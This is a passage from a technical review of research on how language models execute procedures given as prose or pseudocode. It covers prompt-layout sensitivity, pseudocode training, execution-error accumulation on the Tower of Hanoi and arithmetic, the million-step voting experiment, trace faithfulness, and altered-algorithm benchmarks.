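*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found almost no effect of position. It put sets of 2 to 12 requirements in random order, and for any given number of requirements, position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models met each one. Both results can be right if hard requirements benefit from coming early and easy ones from coming late, since these effects may cancel out when a study averages over all requirements.

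Neither study reordered the steps of a procedure. Reordering usually creates a different procedure. For instance, eliminating a candidate before checking for a majority can change the vote count's trace. A fair test could swap steps that don't depend on each other, such as setting two counters to zero. It could also print numbered steps out of sequence to see whether the model follows the numbers or the order on the page.

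### Telling an effect from noise

Sensitivity to layout makes prompts less reliable even if no layout is best on average. A prompt that works in testing may fail when another program strips out its formatting or a company replaces the model. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), Phi-3 models of every size scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions when the format changed. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites an earlier finding that trivial changes, such as to spacing or capitalization, moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

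Sensitivity to layout also makes it hard to compare pseudocode with prose. If two layouts of the same text can differ by 20 points, a 10-point gap between one pseudocode prompt and one prose prompt may reflect quirks of those two prompts more than the difference between pseudocode and prose. Repeating the runs does not solve this, because a wording that happens to lower the score affects every run.

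Suppose a study writes *m* versions of the prompt in each form and runs each version *r* times on the same tasks. Let τ be the standard deviation of the scores between wordings of one form, and σ the standard deviation between runs of one wording. If both are the same for the two forms, the measured gap between the forms has a standard error of

√(2(τ² + σ²/r) / m)

If the standard deviation is 5 points between wordings (τ) and 2 points between runs of the same wording (σ), running one wording of each form ten times gives a standard error of 7.1 points for the difference between forms. A gap smaller than about 14 points could then easily be chance. Running ten wordings of each form once takes the same number of runs but reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, which is enough to detect a gap of about 5 points.

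The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Xu and Wu averaged the five runs of each task and then compared conditions task by task. Treating all 900 runs per model as independent would have made the results look too precise, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. They calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and comparison. Many of the reported differences between prose and pseudocode are smaller than that.

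Using many tasks, each with its own prompt, also helps to average out lucky wordings. Mishra and colleagues wrote separate pseudocode for 132 tasks, so a few well-chosen phrases are unlikely to explain their overall gain. But using many tasks can't average out a feature that all the prompts share, such as the closing function call. Varying that feature within each form would show how much it contributes.

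Tong and colleagues' proof relies on the assumption that prose varies in more irrelevant ways than code does. Testing several wordings of each form would also test this assumption. If that variation affects answers, scores should differ more between prose wordings than between code wordings of the same procedure. Scores also vary with code style, as *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* showed.

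## Training models to restate instructions as pseudocode

People who find pseudocode tedious to write could let the model write it. In 2023, Mishra and colleagues suggested training models on pseudocode instructions, and several of them later did so. In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following* (2025), Kumar, Murthy and colleagues trained small models to restate each instruction as pseudocode before answering it. These models followed instructions somewhat better than models trained on the same examples without pseudocode. But the researchers didn't test a prose restatement of the same length, so the gain may have little to do with code. Another team has since achieved much larger gains by training models to predict what programs do, using explanations in prose.

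### What the model writes before its answer

The user types an ordinary request, such as "Name three French rivers in capital letters, separated by semicolons." The trained model begins its response with something like this invented example:

```
def name_rivers() -> str:
    # find three rivers in France
    rivers = find_rivers(country="France", number=3)
    # put them in capitals, separated by semicolons
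    return join(capitals(rivers), separator="; ")

>>> name_rivers()
```

It then gives the answer, "LOIRE; SEINE; RHÔNE". Markers around the pseudocode allow software to remove it, so the user never has to write or read any code. However, in the training example that the paper prints, the request ends with a sentence asking for pseudocode first, which the prose version lacks. Software would presumably have to add that sentence to each request.

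The researchers took about 250,000 training examples from Tulu v2, a public collection of instructions and responses. Mixtral 8x7B wrote most of the pseudocode, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. For the language tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, they also had Mixtral try to answer from the pseudocode alone. If it failed but had succeeded with the original instruction, a model revised the pseudocode. They did not revise the pseudocode for open-ended requests, because a revision could add hints about the answer, and they wanted to test the effect of restatement alone.

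They trained each base model (one without instruction tuning) twice, once on the original examples and once on the same examples with pseudocode added.

### Gains and losses

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, covered five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 11 benchmarks. It reported relative gains of 3–19% on instruction-following. A revision in March 2026 has six models and 12 benchmarks, and reports gains of 8–21%. These are some of the scores from the first version, in percent, with prose training first and pseudocode training second:

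| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | GSM8K | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 / 46 | 40 / 47 | 33 / 44 | 82 / 89 | 66 / 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 / 37 | 36 / 45 | 12 / 29 | 74 / 54 | 40 / 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 / 45 | 40 / 47 | 52 / 63 | 95 / 94 | 62 / 58 |
| Granite 8B Code | 38 / 46 | 38 / 31 | 9 / 43 | 71 / 57 | 54 / 49 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44 / 47 | 54 / 49 | 2 / 14 | 16 / 7 | 38 / 33 |

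IFEval tests whether a model follows rules about wording and format, and FollowBench adds requirements to an instruction one at a time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC contains school science questions.

Averaged over the four instruction-following benchmarks in that version, the gains were only 1 to 6 percentage points. They look larger in relative terms because the initial scores were low. Mathematics scores rose in 12 of 15 comparisons, but scores on common sense and general reasoning fell in 11 of 20. Mistral lost 20 points on ARC, and Granite 8B Code lost 14.

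ComplexBench, another instruction-following benchmark, is more relevant to procedures because some of its instructions depend on conditions. On instructions with a single condition, pseudocode training helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no difference to the other. With three or more levels of nested conditions, all five improved, by 4 to 17 points. This is consistent with the idea that writing out the branches helps a model keep track of them.

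Other multi-step instructions remained very hard. In KCIF, the model must answer a multiple-choice question and change the answer in some way, such as by altering its text or format. The models' scores were 81% to 97% lower on average than when they only had to print the letter of the right option, whichever training they had received.

In the revision's corrected results, pseudocode training raised the average programming score for three of these five models and lowered it for two. The first version had also reported large losses in programming, with Qwen2.5 dropping from 60% to 5.5% of tasks solved on one set of Python tasks. The revision attributes these losses to a bug in the evaluation code.

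The paper's significance tests don't show which of the other differences are real. The team drew a random tenth of the test questions 500 times and treated the 500 pairs of averages as separate observations. Redrawing the same questions adds no information, but it produces tiny p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

### Would a prose restatement work as well?

The pseudocode gives a model many extra tokens in which to work before it answers, and those might help in any form. Kumar and colleagues did not include a fair control, which would train another copy of each model to restate the instruction in prose, at about the same length and with the same requirements.

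The mathematics results suggest that the extra text matters. The prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning, but the sample answers from prose-trained models show no intermediate steps. Asked how many sheep three cities have together, the prose-trained Llama replied "C. Response: 4", as if to a multiple-choice question; the correct answer is 260. Asked about a worker's weekly pay, the pseudocode-trained Llama wrote separate lines of pseudocode for regular and overtime pay, then worked out each amount in prose. Its pseudocode was a plan for solving the problem, even though the team had tried to limit the pseudocode to restatement.

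Some of the differences may also reflect whether a model gave a usable answer. Granite 3.1 scored 16% and 7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. It must often have written something the scoring software couldn't match to an option.

Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *PGPO* (2025) trained four models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, using a pseudocode plan, a plan in executable code or no plan. Pseudocode gave the best result in all eight comparisons. The executable plans were longer, but they did worse than no plan in five of the eight. The researchers think that models find executable code harder to write and that its extra detail distracts them later.

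Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-form Planning*, come closest to the missing control. They trained models on two million examples to write a pseudocode plan before answering. Across 13 benchmarks, this gave an average relative gain of 25.1% over training the models to answer directly. They also report that training on prose plans helped moderately and that code plans helped more. However, the model that wrote the plans for the training data was given the finished response and summarised its logic, so these gains don't show that restating the instruction alone would help.

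### When the restatement is wrong

A restatement can also lead the model to the wrong procedure. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time without a restatement, 85% after an accurate one and 40% after a wrong one. Restating then helps only if fewer than a third of the restatements are wrong, because 0.85 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.70.

The best evidence on how often models restate instructions wrongly comes from the preparation of the training data. On the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, Mixtral's answers exactly matched the reference 32.5% of the time with the original instructions but only 22.9% with its own pseudocode, so at least 29% of the answers it got right from prose became wrong. Revising the pseudocode raised the score to 29.8%, which still means that at least 8% became wrong. Wrong restatements may not explain all of these failures, because Mixtral could also have misread accurate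 pseudocode or answered in the wrong format. But the revisions relied on known correct answers, which nobody has for a new request.

These figures probably overstate the risk for the trained models, because Mixtral saw only the pseudocode. A trained model still has the original instruction and can recover details missing from the pseudocode. In the example about weekly pay, the call that calculated overtime included the normal rate of $10 but not the overtime multiplier of 1.2. The model applied the multiplier anyway and got the right answer.

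The training data may teach models to write faulty pseudocode, then ignore it and do what the user meant. In one training example, the user asks for a short story about a career decision. The pseudocode extracts the main character's name from the request, which names nobody, and describes the result as "code". The response is still an ordinary story about a woman called Sophie.

Sometimes the pseudocode can't have affected the answer. The paper includes nine outputs from pseudocode-trained models. In four, the model wrote its answer or its working before the pseudocode, and in a fifth it wrote no pseudocode. In one of the four, the task was a fill-in-the-blank question with two options. The model's pseudocode tests only whether option 1 fits and otherwise returns an error message, so it can never return option 2. The right answer was 2, but the model had already answered 1. Nine examples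 are too few to show how often this happens, but they make it doubtful that the restatement guides every answer.

In another example, the instruction was to write a film review entirely in lower case. Qwen2.5 restated this as a function call with `case="lower"` and complied, while the prose-trained Qwen2.5 used capitals. In a third example, Llama was told to write a summary without commas. Its pseudocode omitted that rule, and its summary was full of commas. The prose-trained Llama used commas too, so the omission may not have been the cause.

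### Teaching execution with prose traces

Models can also be trained directly on code execution. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) ran Python functions in an interpreter and recorded how the variables changed line by line. They then used Qwen3-32B to turn each record into a prose explanation, such as "the second element becomes 1 because 1 + 0 is greater than 0". They discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, which left about 80 million for general functions and 115,000 for solutions to programming-contest problems.

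They trained Qwen2.5 models on these explanations along with other reasoning data. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model predicts a program's output and receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table shows the percentage of outputs the models predicted correctly on the first attempt, with and without the prose traces in the training data.

| Model | Stage | Programs | Without traces | With traces |
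|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before reinforcement learning | Short functions | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before reinforcement learning | Short functions | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | After reinforcement learning | Contest solutions | 57.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | After reinforcement learning | Contest solutions | 75.7 | 79.7 |

Because both versions of each model had the same training budget before reinforcement learning, extra training can't explain the gains of 27 to 30 points on short functions. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of CWM, a larger open model for code, from 30.3% to 89.6% on the same contest solutions.

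These results show that training on prose traces can make a model execute code much more accurately, but not that prose is the best format, because Maimon and colleagues did not also train a matching model on the JSON-like format that CWM's developers had used. Maimon and colleagues chose prose because it resembles the reasoning that models already produce, can explain a step's purpose and can summarise a long loop.

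The explanations aren't always correct, because the filter checked only the final output. In one published example, the explanation mentions "incrementally adding 1", but every value in the list after the first stays at 1. The team did tell Qwen3-32B to follow the recorded values even if the names in the code suggested something else. The trained models still struggle with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms.

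### What carries over to prompts

A prompt can't give a model this training, and imitating the trained behaviour may make results worse. Maimon and colleagues built a routine in which a model writes a program, predicts its output on the example tests, and uses the predictions to fix it. With a version of CWM trained both to write programs and to predict their outputs, the routine solved 63.2% of one set of contest problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve them. When models without this training used the routine, their first-attempt scores fell. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on one set of problems and 20.1 on another, while the standard version of CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4. The models often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback.

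The Mixtral scores are more directly useful to someone who writes prompts, because they compare two ways of prompting the same model. They suggest that having a model convert an instruction to pseudocode and then discarding the original is risky. Puerto and colleagues likewise found that code prompts did much worse without the original text in the comments. Keeping both and checking the pseudocode against the instruction before the model continues is safer. This check could catch a missing rule, such as the ban on commas, but none of the trained models had it.

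The training results also limit how far a comparison of prompts generalises. A model that executes code poorly may need the prompt to spell out every intermediate value, while a later version trained on traces may write these values down without being asked. Users usually can't tell how a commercial model was trained, so they would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

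## Execution errors when the whole algorithm is given

When a prompt specifies every step of an algorithm and the model uses that algorithm, any wrong answer is an execution error. Three teams have tested models this way since 2025, and all found that accuracy falls as the procedure gets longer, even when each step is simple. How fast it falls depends on the model, and probably also on how much of its work the prompt makes it write down. In another experiment, a small model completed more than a million steps without a mistake, but ordinary software gave it the steps one at a time.

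### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one error spoils the result. The chance of completing *n* steps correctly is then *p*ⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps correctly in about 37% of runs. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps correctly in about 90% of runs and 1,000 steps in about 37%.

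The calculation is a simplification because a model may notice a mistake and go back, and some errors don't affect the answer. It still shows why a model that looks almost perfect on short procedures can fail on most long ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi with its solution attached

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is short:

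```
function solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        move disk n from source to target
        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The function moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

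Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle to test reasoning models. The standard prompt gives the rules and asks for a complete list of moves. A second version adds pseudocode for the recursive solution, which the model can use "as a scratchpad". Most of the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with 25 samples for each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens of output. An answer with any wrong move was counted as wrong.

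With the standard prompt, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek's R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. Adding the pseudocode did not improve performance. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The researchers had expected that following an algorithm would take far less computation than finding one, so they concluded that reasoning models are poor at executing logical steps.

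Perhaps the pseudocode didn't help because the models already knew the algorithm, which is a standard programming exercise. If so, both prompts tested execution, and the pseudocode couldn't improve the models' choice of procedure. The prompt also offered the algorithm only as an aid, so the models were free to ignore it.

Shojaee and colleagues answer the first point with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one gap between them and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. Giving models an algorithm didn't meaningfully improve their results here either. But this algorithm is a trial-and-error search, not a list of steps to the solution, and it leaves one step, `TryMove`, undefined. With two checkers on each side, its first two moves lead to a dead end. A model that followed it would have to make and undo many moves that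 aren't part of the solution, so this puzzle is a poor test of whether models can execute a given solution.

### The dispute over the result

Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse mainly reflects the design of the experiment. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. Its first objection concerns the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits into 64,000 tokens, so the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks. Lawsen accepts this but suggests that models deliberately stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

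In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the failures start with wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that only shortened its answer would list correct moves and then stop. Some answers may have been cut short, but that doesn't explain the early mistakes. Random token sampling wasn't the main cause either, since R1 also failed at eight disks with the temperature set to zero.

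The second objection concerns the scoring. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even a constant error rate looks like a collapse when the results are plotted against the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Lawsen makes a similar calculation per token but argues that it isn't a fundamental limit, because models may recognise their limitations and adapt. A constant error rate also doesn't fit all of the results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten.

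Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen acknowledges that the trials were too few for firm conclusions. The result is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they could carry out its 32,767 moves themselves. If anything, it supports the view that the original failures were execution errors.

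A final objection was that some of the study's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. This was correct, and the researchers have removed those puzzles, but it doesn't affect the tests with a supplied algorithm, which did not include River Crossing. Panda and colleagues also mention a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which found that performance varies substantially with the task's design and complexity.

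The evidence still supports the narrower finding that reasoning models from early 2025 usually made a mistake somewhere in a few hundred moves, whether or not the prompt included the algorithm. This matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure in text. It doesn't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, since a person who knows the algorithm well might also make a mistake in 255 moves.

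### Long arithmetic procedures

The arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues are a cleaner test because each step names one operation and the two values it needs. Across 15 models and 55,000 procedures, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Allowing steps to use values from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, lowered accuracy by another 23.85 percentage points on average. The best model, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, scored 60.0% overall, and the worst, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 1.5%.

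These averages combine weak models that fail at almost any length with strong ones that can handle long procedures, and additions with much harder multiplications, so they don't describe any single model. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, 63% accuracy after 5 steps would fall to about 0.02% after 95, far below the actual 20%.

The decline also has causes other than losing track of the steps. Models scored 34.74 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰. A model can therefore fail because the arithmetic is too hard, even if it selects the right values to multiply. The reference program also rounds such large numbers when the inputs are decimals, so even an exact answer might not match its output.

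Missing answers were another cause. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 24.63 points between the shortest and longest procedures, which could account for more than half of the fall in accuracy. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructs the model to show every intermediate step but also to output only the answer. A model that follows the second instruction cannot write out the steps.

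All the procedures are written in the same form, so the study can't show whether prose or pseudocode would work better. Its newest models, such as Kimi K2.5, are open-weight, and it includes no commercial frontier models. The other studies in this section all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models would probably fail only at greater lengths than those studies report.

### A formula for the errors

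Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula for how accuracy falls with length. They assume that small errors build up inside the network as it processes more tokens, and that the model produces a wrong token once the largest error crosses a threshold. The error can point in *q* directions, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. Its size in each direction follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The probability of a completely correct answer is then

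accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where *r* is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function, and γ(s, x) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x. The researchers estimate *q* and *r* separately for each model and task. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this simple case, where *r* = 0.0001, to one with independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

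| Steps | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Under the formula, a model's accuracy is almost perfect up to a certain length and then drops quickly. A short test can therefore be very misleading about how the model will do on a longer procedure. The Tower of Hanoi results look similar, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly perfect at five disks and failing from about eight.

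The researchers ran about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in almost every case, while one that assumed independent errors did not. But a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves, and a version in which errors grow with the square root of length fitted equally well on average. The formula is therefore more convincing as a description than as an explanation of what goes wrong in the network.

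Several prompts included explicit algorithms. In one, the model had to list the first *c* moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks. The algorithm identifies the disk to move by the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order. Another prompt included full pseudocode, with a rule for ties, for choosing non-adjacent items from a list with the largest possible sum.

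The published values of *q* and *r* imply that accuracy drops to 50% at about these lengths:

| Task | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, algorithm given (moves) | 37 | 69 | 130 |
| Non-adjacent items, pseudocode given (items in list) | 55 | 90 | 85 |
| Addition, no algorithm (digits) | 19 | 20 | formula fails |
| Addition, algorithm given (digits) | 36 | 27 | 46 |
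| Multiplication by 7,869, usual method (digits) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Multiplication by 7,869, labelled digits (digits) | not tested | 17 | not tested |

The addition results are the most useful for writing prompts because they compare the same task with and without an algorithm. R1 could add numbers almost twice as long when the prompt supplied an algorithm, and Flash also improved. These gains contrast with the Tower of Hanoi result of Shojaee and colleagues, probably because the addition prompt, besides describing a method, required the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them, add each pair and carry, and write out the result of every stage. These written results resemble the printed values in Chae and colleagues' pseudocode.

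When Gemini 2.5 Pro was only asked to add, its accuracy was erratic and didn't follow the formula at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt imposed one algorithm, its accuracy followed the formula, as one would expect if the model was then using the same method for every length. This indirect evidence suggests that supplying a procedure can make a model's behaviour more uniform even on a task it has already learned.

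The multiplication results show that two correct procedures for the same task can differ greatly in how easy they are to execute. The usual method lists one partial product for each digit and adds them up. The alternative labels each digit with its place and calculates each digit of the answer separately, which helps the model find the right values. Flash did better with this method than Pro with the usual one. The new prompt was also much longer, asked for more intermediate values and told the model to check its conversions, so the labels may not be the only cause of the better results.

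### A million moves without a mistake

If long outputs cause errors, a program can split the work into short ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, separately for each move.

Every prompt contained the same two rules in prose. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. The prompt also gave the previous move and the position of every disk. The model returned one move and the new positions, which software inserted into the next prompt. The model therefore never had to track earlier moves or a recursion.

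For each move, the system drew several answers and accepted the first one to lead every other answer by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the required lead is *k* votes, the chance of accepting the right answer is

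pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a run without voting would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the risk of error to about one in a billion per move, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a three-vote lead would give only a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a four-vote lead would raise it to 99%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

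The calculation assumes that errors in different answers to the same step are independent. This was mostly true. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The prompt shows the order of the list only through an example, so it might have helped to state that the last number is the top disk.

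Another published answer shows how an execution error can look like an ambiguity in the instructions. The model treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves where there should have been only one, called the instruction ambiguous, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Someone who read only the end of the answer might have tried to fix the rules, although they were not ambiguous.

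The experiment shows that a small model can execute one clear step very reliably, and that prose can be precise enough for this. It doesn't show that the model can follow a million-step procedure by itself, because software handled the repetition and stored the state. The researchers also supplied the strategy. Their method would be harder to apply to a task that doesn't divide into small steps whose answers software can compare.

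Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. If only 40% of the answers to a step are right and the rest agree on the same wrong move, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of accepting the right move from 40% to 23%. Voting would therefore increase errors when most runs misread an instruction in the same way.

### Leaving execution to an interpreter

An interpreter can run the 20-disk solution in seconds, without voting, because it stores every value exactly and always keeps track of the current step. The reference program by Panda and colleagues, about 20 lines of Python, executes step 95 as reliably as step 5.

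Running the model's program in an interpreter removes errors only from P(answer | a, input), the second factor in the sum introduced at the start. The model still chooses the procedure, so if its program for the 15-disk puzzle specifies the wrong target peg, the interpreter will move all 15 disks there without making an illegal move.

Translating a procedure into a program can also introduce mistakes, even if the original was clear. A user who already has working code is therefore better off running it directly than asking a model to rewrite or simulate it. If the procedure is in prose or pseudocode, a few test cases with known answers can catch a bad translation. A correct program then gives correct results regardless of input length.

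Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. They also question whether a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code. But following steps and writing code seem to be different abilities. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the models' programs gave the right answer far more often when an interpreter ran them than when the models simulated them. Someone who just needs the result has little reason to avoid the interpreter.

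The exception is a step that needs judgement, such as deciding whether a message is a complaint. A program can call the model for that step, then do the counting and branching itself. The million-move experiment divided the work in much the same way, with the model making each decision and software keeping the state. The model is still just as likely to misjudge a message, but the program will not miscount the complaints.

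### Whether a trace shows what the model did

When a model executes a procedure in text, its trace is usually the only evidence of how it did so, and that evidence can be misleading. Panda and colleagues print an output in which the Mistral model answers 12, works correctly through all the steps to reach 8, and then answers 12 again. The model can't have got 12 from those steps, even though they are valid.

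Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally and compared this with the model's own explanation. One group of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from human texts, separately from how it learned to add.

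A trace can still be useful if the model writes it before the answer. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A model that first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can use the carried 1 when it generates the next digit. It may still find 6 + 9 by an internal shortcut, but that hardly matters to a user whose procedure only says to add the digits.

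Meyerson and colleagues' design gives a stronger guarantee. Each call receives only the rules, the previous move and the written disk positions, so the next move can't depend on anything else the model worked out earlier. The sequence of accepted moves therefore accurately records the execution from step to step, even though the reasoning inside each call may not be a true account. In a single long answer, the model can write down one value and use another, so a checker needs to compare each step with the values before it and confirm that the final answer follows from the last step.

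## Programs whose rules or steps differ from the familiar ones

A model that receives the code for bubble sort, a standard way of putting a list in order, can get the same answer by executing the code or by just writing the numbers out in order. But if the code is changed to sort from largest to smallest, a model that follows it will return 3, 2, 1, while a model that recalls the usual algorithm will return 1, 2, 3. Several teams have changed familiar programs in this way, or have changed the rules of the programming language. Most of the models they tested did much worse on the changed versions, though one of the strongest did almost as well on short programs.

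### Standard algorithms with small changes

*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* paired five well-known algorithms with altered versions of about the same length and computational complexity. The team used the code that appears most often on GitHub and gave the functions names that don't reveal their purpose. The table shows what four of the pairs return.

| Standard algorithm | Altered version | Input | Standard result | Altered result |
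|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers, a related sequence | 10 | 55 | 12 |
| Bubble sort, ascending | Bubble sort, descending | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Add the whole numbers below *n* | Add the even ones, subtract the odd ones | 10 | 45 | −5 |
| Is *n* prime? | Is *n* + 1 prime? | 10 | No | Yes |

The fifth pair uses Collatz sequences, in which an even number is followed by its half and an odd number by three times itself plus one. One version adds up the whole sequence, and the other adds up only the even numbers. The later paper, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, reports the same experiment and describes all five as sorting algorithms, although only bubble sort is one.

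GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the standard versions over 50 trials. The researchers report that accuracy fell significantly on the altered versions, but they show the scores only in a chart. They conclude that models predict what a function does from a few dominant patterns in its code. In a related test, they asked a version of GPT-3.5 to complete the Padovan function, and the model's third most likely next token belonged to the Fibonacci function.

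Some of the fall may simply be due to the slightly greater work that several of the altered versions require. The Padovan code carries three values from one round to the next, while the Fibonacci code carries two, and the descending sort subtracts two numbers and checks the sign instead of comparing them directly. The pairs also differ in how well they show whether a model is relying on memory. For example, neither 8 nor 9 is prime, so a model that ignored the change to the prime test would still give the right answer for 8.

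Other results from the same study support the idea that models sometimes skip the code. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to simulate sorting programs on 40 numbers, it wrote much less than for shorter lists but was still accurate. It had stopped simulating and just printed the sorted list, which the team calls "lazy execution". This shortcut gives the right output for any correct ascending sort, but not for programs that only look like one.

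One further variant of descending sort reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to zero. It replaces the swap of two neighbours with these lines:

```python
v[j] = max(v[j], v[j+1])
v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

This code doesn't swap the two values, though the team presents it as a more convoluted way of swapping. The first line overwrites `v[j]` before the second line uses it, so the list 1, 2 becomes 2, 2. If the reference answers came from running this code, a model that assumed it was a working sort would nearly always be marked wrong, and so would a model that understood what the researchers intended.

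### Asking for line-by-line execution

To discourage shortcuts, the team devised a prompt called Chain of Simulation. It presents the program, then instructs the model to simulate it one instruction at a time, report the state at the end of each repetition, and think step by step before giving the output for a particular input. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt also elicits reasoning, but the model can base that reasoning on the function's probable purpose. Chain of Simulation requires a record of what each line does, which should make a changed line harder to overlook.

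The new prompt slightly improved accuracy on the altered algorithms in almost every case. On other tasks, its effect depended on the model. GPT-4 did better on sequences of simple assignments and worse on nested loops, where one repetition runs inside another. Llama 3's results were roughly the opposite. The researchers think GPT-4 normally guesses the result of nested loops from their pattern, and they note that it wrote far less than Llama 3 on the more complex ones. These guesses were often right, so making GPT-4 work through every repetition replaced a good shortcut with a long calculation in which it could make mistakes.

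Line-by-line execution is therefore most useful when there is reason to distrust the shortcut, as with an altered algorithm. For a standard algorithm, executing each line may only add chances for error.

### A small language with its own rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes what a program's symbols mean, whereas an altered algorithm still uses them in their usual sense. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language with integer variables, assignments, conditions and loops. The prompt contains a program and a full set of formal rules for executing it.

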